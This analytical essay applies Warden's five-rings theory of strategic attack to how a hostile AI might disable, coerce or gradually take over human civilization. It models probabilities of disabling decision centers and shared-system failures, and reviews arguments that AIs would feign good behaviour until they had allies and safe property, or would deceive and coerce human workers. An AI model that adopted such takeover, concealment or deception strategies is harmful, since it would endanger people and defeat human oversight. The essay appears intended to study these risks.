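| Plan | If the elders abandon the president | If the elders rally to him |
|---|---|---|
| Black out the capital | 90% | 10% |
| Close the railway tunnel | 60% | 50% |

The blackout is the better plan only if the planners put the chance that the elders will abandon the president above about 57 percent. If they have no idea what the elders will do, they should close the tunnel. A powerful modeler could test thousands of plans against thousands of possible versions of Ardia and discard any plan that fails badly in too many of them, without having to predict which version is real.

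However, the real Ardia has to resemble one of the versions the modeler considered. If a neighboring country starts flying in fuel and no version included that, closing the tunnel may achieve very little. This matters less in a long campaign, because the attackers can notice the flights and change the plan. A blockade suits the method well because its commanders can tighten it, relax it or move their ships every week.

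### A single surprise attack

Control helps much less in a parallel attack, because most of the weapons land before the attackers can correct anything. They can change their plan for the second week, but they cannot surprise the enemy again or bring back an official they killed who might have ordered the withdrawal.

Planners cannot rehearse the attack properly either. Crews can practice their flights, and engineers can test a weapon on a transformer like Ardia's, but nobody can practice the collapse of Ardia. A simulated rehearsal is only as good as its model. If the modeler wrongly assumes that the elders care most about money, all million runs will repeat that error.

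The agreement among those runs can make planners far too confident. Suppose the plan succeeds in 95 percent of simulations, but there is a 30 percent chance that the model is wrong about something essential, in which case the plan works only 10 percent of the time. The true chance of success is:

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 ≈ 0.70

Running another million simulations would leave it at 70 percent. To raise it, the planners need evidence from the real Ardia about whether the model is right.

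They could get some in advance by studying how the country coped with an accidental blackout, or by secretly disabling one substation and watching what happens. They would learn about repairs and backup generators from a small test, but little about what the elders would do if the power, the telephones and the president all disappeared on the same night. A test large enough to show that would warn Ardia that an attack was coming.

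An attacker with overwhelming strength can recover from a wrong prediction by striking again. Wrong predictions are most dangerous for an attacker that would be destroyed if its first attempt failed, as a hostile AI might be.

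## Could a hostile AI treat human civilization as five rings?

A hostile AI here means a system, or a large group of cooperating systems, that can plan at least as well as people and tries to take control from them. Several writers have argued that such an AI could defeat humanity, and some use military terms. Their arguments don't rely on Warden, so any link to the five rings is an inference. Military writers have mostly applied the rings to enemies smaller than humanity as a whole. Riggins (1995), in *Out of the Web and Into the Revolution*, asked whether the theory would survive the spread of information technology, but he was still thinking of nations.

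The comparison is useful because the AI would face Warden's problem of disabling a much larger opponent before that opponent could respond.

### Humanity ring by ring

| Ring | In a state | For humanity as a whole | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | One government and its communications | Almost 200 governments and many other institutions | Nobody commands them all |
| Organic essentials | Energy, food, money | Many separate supplies, partly joined by trade | Nobody outside can send replacements |
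| Infrastructure | Roads, ports, factories | Regional networks with some worldwide links | The attacker needs it too |
| Population | Citizens | About 8 billion people | Some of them keep the attacker running |
| Fielded forces | One country's army and police | The armed forces of rival states | They protect separate centers, often from one another |

Humanity is not what Warden called a strategic entity, because nobody directs it, although it sustains itself. It also doesn't clearly meet Clausewitz's condition for having a center of gravity. Governments depend on one another much less than ministries within one government do, so if one government stopped functioning, the others could still act without its orders.

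Coercing human civilization would be difficult because no president or UN secretary-general could surrender for everyone. An AI would have to coerce governments one at a time, and those it had not yet reached could learn from what happened to the others.

Paralysis is difficult for a different reason. In a war between states it has to last only until the enemy concedes or the attacker's troops arrive. A hostile AI would have no outside power behind it to occupy the planet and impose terms, so it would have to keep people disorganized until it could protect itself without them. Suppose it has disabled the governments of all nine nuclear-armed states, and each has a 1 percent chance of recovering on any given day. The chance that none has recovered after 30 days is:

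0.99^(9 × 30) = 0.99²⁷⁰ ≈ 0.07

After ten days it would still be 40 percent. The quick result Warden hoped for would not help an attacker that needs a lasting one.

Humanity is more vulnerable than a state in one respect. A country that loses its factories can often import what they made, but if every country lost the same kinds of factories at once, none would have spare goods to sell.

### Nine centers or fifty

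Suppose an AI has a 95 percent chance of disabling any single center of decision, and that the outcomes are independent. Its chance of disabling all n centers is 0.95ⁿ. For the nine nuclear-armed states this is about 63 percent, and for fifty centers it is about 8 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of disabling all fifty, the AI would need a 99.9 percent chance of disabling each.

The assumed 95 percent is generous. Nuclear-armed states have spent decades preparing to retaliate after a surprise attack, and even Iran kept fighting in 2026 without many of its commanders. If the AI's chance of success against each center were 80 percent, its chance against all nine would be 13 percent.

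But the AI may not need to disable every center. If it could tolerate up to five surviving centers out of fifty, its chance of success would rise from 8 to 96 percent. The calculation is therefore a strong argument against the AI's success only if a few surviving centers could still stop it. A single nuclear-armed state might be able to, but a small country that couldn't reach the AI's computers might not.

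The assumption of independence also favors the defenders. Countries use many of the same suppliers, software and networks, so a single failure could affect several governments. Let s be the chance that one shared system decides the outcome for every center, so that they all fail or all survive together. The AI's chance of disabling all of them becomes:

s × 0.95 + (1 − s) × 0.95ⁿ

| Chance that a shared system decides the outcome (s) | All nine fail | All fifty fail |
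|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 8% |
| 25% | 71% | 30% |
| 50% | 79% | 51% |
| 75% | 87% | 73% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |

The chance of disabling any one center is 95 percent in every row. Shared dependence matters little in an attack on nine centers but a great deal in an attack on fifty. When s is 100 percent, having many centers gives no protection.

Shared dependence also makes failure worse for the attacker. If all nine centers depend on one system and the attack fails to disable it, the AI faces nine working governments that may know it attacked them. If the centers were independent, an attack that failed against at least one of the nine would leave exactly one working about four times out of five.

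Nobody knows the value of s. It probably varies by function, since armed forces keep some communications separate from civilian ones. Governments can lower it by making their backups independent of the systems they are meant to replace.

### Ten hours without power

The blackout of April 28, 2025 shows how a shared system can fail and how people behave when it does. At 12:33 p.m., continental Spain and Portugal lost all electricity for around ten hours. González del Pozo (2025) reports that more than 50 million people lost power. Nobody had attacked the grid. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, a panel of 49 experts traced the failure to many interacting causes, including poor voltage control and a cascade of generators disconnecting in Spain.

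Portugal lost power along with Spain, but the rest of the European system they were connected to had no significant disturbance. A failure in one part of a shared system therefore does not always spread to the rest, and the bottom row of the table is an extreme case.

In Warden's terms, most of one ring had stopped working, and the failure quickly affected other rings. *Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025), a paper by emergency doctors, describes the result. Traffic signals went dark, most gas stations could not pump fuel, and some calls to the emergency number did not connect. None of Spain's ambulance services had a plan for a blackout. Some crews had older radios that would have worked, but they did not know how to use them. The services improvised by suspending non-urgent transport, watching each ambulance's fuel and oxygen, and plugging vehicles into hospital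 generators.

Most people stayed calm. Spain's state polling institute, CIS, surveyed residents of the mainland within days of the blackout, and 88.2 percent rated the behavior of those around them as good or very good (*88.2% positively valued civic behavior during the blackout*, 2025). About 78 percent said they had not been afraid, though González del Pozo found more fear among women, young adults and the unemployed. Brito (2025) reported in *No power, no problem* that people in Barcelona filled the squares to sunbathe, read or play chess. Others hurried to buy batteries and candles, Beliaeva Bander (2025) reported in *'I filled my bathtub with water'*.

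People also got news from the radio, which 62.1 percent of respondents in the CIS survey had listened to that day. About 60 percent thought the government had told them too little, but they didn't need its instructions to behave well. This is some evidence against Douhet's expectation of a popular revolt.

The blackout still killed people, and officials missed most of the deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, compared deaths in Spain and Portugal with the number expected without it. In Spain they estimated 167 extra deaths over that day and the next two, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, while officials had confirmed seven. They found no clear increase in Portugal. Over the full week, the increase in Spain was not clear either, perhaps because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they would have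 otherwise.

Coping with a ten-hour blackout doesn't show that a society could cope in the same way for weeks, because people can live on what they have stored for ten hours. If a hospital has three days of generator fuel, a ten-hour blackout uses about 14 percent of it and patients notice very little. A four-day blackout would use all of it and leave the hospital without power for the last day. Some reserves were already running out in Spain, since a portable oxygen concentrator lasts two to eight hours on its battery.

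The circumstances were also favorable. The weather was mild, the government was intact, and nobody was attacking the repair crews. France and Morocco supplied power to help restart the Spanish grid, which no outsider could do in a worldwide blackout. Konstantinoudis and Riou warn against generalizing from one event and cite larger effects elsewhere. After a typhoon cut power in Tokyo in 2019, deaths rose by about 11 percent over three days, compared with 2.4 percent in Spain. People may also behave very differently if they begin to doubt that the power will return than if they expect it back by evening.

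### An attacker that needs its target

An air force can bomb another country's power stations without cutting power to its own bases, which use different ones. A hostile AI that attacked the organic essentials, infrastructure and population rings would damage systems that its own computers depend on. Those rings provide the electricity, replacement chips and maintenance workers that keep the computers running.

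The AI's dependence also limits how far it could exploit shared systems. The systems whose failure is most likely to bring down many governments at once are the ones everybody uses, and the AI would probably be using them too. It would have to cause a failure wide enough to disable its opponents but not itself. Since such effects are hard to predict, the failure might easily spread too far.

A hostile AI would need electricity more urgently than new chips. Without electricity, its computers would stop as soon as their backup power ran out, but chips wear out slowly. If, for illustration, 10 percent of its remaining machines failed each year and it could replace none of them, it would still have half its original machines after about six and a half years. A large stock of chips would therefore give it time to learn to make more, but only if it could keep the power on.

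Automation would change AI's need for human labor more than its other needs. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that AI still relies on people for physical work such as replacing failed servers. In response, a reader thought this would soon change and suggested banning humanoid robots, partly so that computers would keep needing people, but acknowledged that other countries might build the robots anyway. Sexton's memo for the think tank Third Way, *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, describes robotics as developing more gradually than chatbots. If so, AI systems may be able to plan an attack some time before they could survive its consequences.

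If keeping an AI's computers running takes 20 kinds of work and machines can do 19, the AI still needs people for the last one. To do without people, it needs robots that can build and repair other robots, and the mines, factories and power stations that supply those robots.

However, an AI could need human workers without needing humanity's consent. It might need only a few million people out of 8 billion, and it could pay them, threaten them or deceive them about whom they were working for. Human rulers have often governed populations that did not want them. An AI's dependence on human labor protects people best if the workers know what they are maintaining and can agree to stop.

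Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect a superhuman AI to destroy humanity, do not think it would need people for long. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on their book's website, they argue that humans would only slow down a superintelligence building a power plant or designing an experiment. They may be right about an AI that already has better machines, but their answer does not settle how it would manage before it had them.

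### The case that AI could win

Holden Karnofsky argued in detail in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could defeat humanity even if they were no cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them. He set aside the question of why they would attack.

He assumed that training the first AI with human-level skills would take 10³⁰ computer operations and that running it would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power that trained it could then run it for:

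10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year, which is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the American armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and make more copies. Karnofsky compared them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet.

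The size of this population matters only if its members cooperate. The online reply *Some thoughts on "AI could defeat all of us combined"* objected that Karnofsky's argument assumes AIs can coordinate smoothly. Karnofsky had stated this premise openly, but much of his argument depends on it. For example, he relies on it to dismiss the hope that AIs from different companies and governments would keep one another in check. Copies of one system might well cooperate more easily than people do, but it is less clear that systems from rival developers would, especially if people could reward those that exposed the others.

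Karnofsky also recognized that the AIs would be seriously vulnerable at first, because people who realized what was happening could shut down or attack the few areas where most of the servers were. He therefore expected AIs to behave well until they had human allies and some property safe from shutdown. He compared this to a civil war, in which rebels avoid hopeless early attacks and wait until they can act together. Until they had safe property, the AIs would fit Warden's diagram better than humanity does, because they would depend on a few places.

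But his AIs do not follow Warden's order of attack. They first build resources to rival humanity's, then overpower its armed forces or take control of their equipment. Taking control of the equipment comes closest to paralysis, because the soldiers could survive but be unable to fight.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on intelligence than on numbers. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they compare a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish, which will predictably beat a human champion even though nobody can predict its moves. They call the outcome of a conflict with AI an "easy call" and its exact course a "hard call". They add that an AI can copy itself almost instantly, while people need about 20 years to raise an adult.

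The chess comparison is a good answer to the common objection that the prediction fails without an exact plan. But chess players start with equal forces and can see the whole board. Even a very strong program may lose to a good player if it starts without its queen. A hostile AI might start in a much worse position, with its opponents owning the computers it runs on.

Their institute, MIRI, answers this in its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, which warns that a superintelligent adversary "will not offer a fair fight" and would make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could strike decisively. In chess terms, the AI would in effect wait to start the game until it had enough pieces. The argument then depends on whether it could gain that much strength without anyone noticing, and whether it could safely wait while people improved their defenses or built rival systems. MIRI's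 research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90 percent if governments do not act aggressively soon, which is far more confidence than the chess comparison alone can justify.

### Survival and resistance

Researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, began from the opposite view. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival, because they thought humans were "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed".

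The team then tried to prove itself wrong by working through several kinds of global catastrophe. It concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but not impossible, and that it could not happen by accident. An AI would need all of the following:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to win human help and hide its actions for long enough
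- the ability to keep operating without people

The last requirement arises because the AI depends on the society it is attacking. Killing everyone would take further action after that society had begun to collapse, when the AI could no longer count on human workers.

RAND's work is good evidence that dispersion protects the species. It provides much less evidence about whether an AI could disable organized resistance, because the team deliberately excluded any catastrophe that some people would survive, including the collapse of society. Vermeer noted that a few thousand survivors might eventually revive the species. But a few thousand people in scattered settlements could not retake a power station from an army of machines. RAND would count this outcome as a failed attempt at extinction, while Warden would call it paralysis and Karnofsky would call it defeat.

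Karnofsky and RAND can therefore both be right. An AI would have to find and kill people in every remote valley to cause extinction, but it would only have to stop people from acting together on a large scale to end organized resistance.

A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, an online reply to the study, argued that humans would lose control first, which would make everything afterward easier. An AI that already ruled could take its time and order some people to act against others. In that case, dispersion would protect people less in the long run. The question then becomes how an AI would gain control, which RAND did not set out to answer.

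### Taking over a system that still works

An AI that needs a working civilization might do better to take it over than to paralyze it. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that an AI takeover "would mostly not be military". Other writers have drawn on earlier conquests, and their examples give mixed support to Warden's emphasis on the inner ring.

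*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* describes the closest case to an attack on leadership. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled the capital through him. The inhabitants began to rebel anyway, and the Spaniards had to fight their way out with heavy losses. They recovered by allying with Tlaxcala, a city that was already thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs. A hostile AI could not control humanity by capturing a single leader, because humanity doesn't have one, but it could exploit human divisions by allying with some groups against others.

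*Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares a superintelligence to the Normans, who defeated the English army in 1066 and then took control of land, law and church offices. The Normans wanted England to keep functioning so they could live off it, and they needed English farmers for that. An AI with its own robots would have less reason to keep people alive.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any attack or conspiracy among AIs. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote, buy things and go on strike and, less obviously, because these systems cannot work without people. In the United States, pay for labor has long made up around 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. A government that needs taxes from workers has a reason to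 keep them healthy and reasonably content.

If AI does the work better and more cheaply than people, firms that insist on human workers and managers will lose business to firms that don't. Wages will shrink as a share of the economy, and people will have less to spend unless governments redistribute much more. States funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to citizens. Companies enriched by AI can spend money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think people might at first remain comfortable while losing influence, but could later be unable to afford even land, energy and food.

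In Warden's model, this is almost the opposite of paralysis. Every ring keeps working, perhaps better than before, but people matter less in each of them. A government could fully control its territory and hardly need its population. There would be no opening attack to warn anyone, so defenses against a surprise attack would be of little use.

The argument is plausible about incentives but less certain about the outcome. Norway earns a great deal from oil, which few of its citizens produce, and is still a democracy. Its democratic institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, which suggests that societies can protect themselves if they act early. But Norway still needs human soldiers, police and officials, and the theory concerns a world that no longer needs them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep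 progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment or a political backlash might interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition between firms and between countries puts whoever stops first at a disadvantage.

As long as AI needs people to run power stations and replace servers, a hostile AI that attacked civilization would endanger itself, and governments and companies have a reason to look after the people who do this work. Robots that could do these jobs would make an attack safer for the AI. They would also make it easier for people to lose influence even without an attack.
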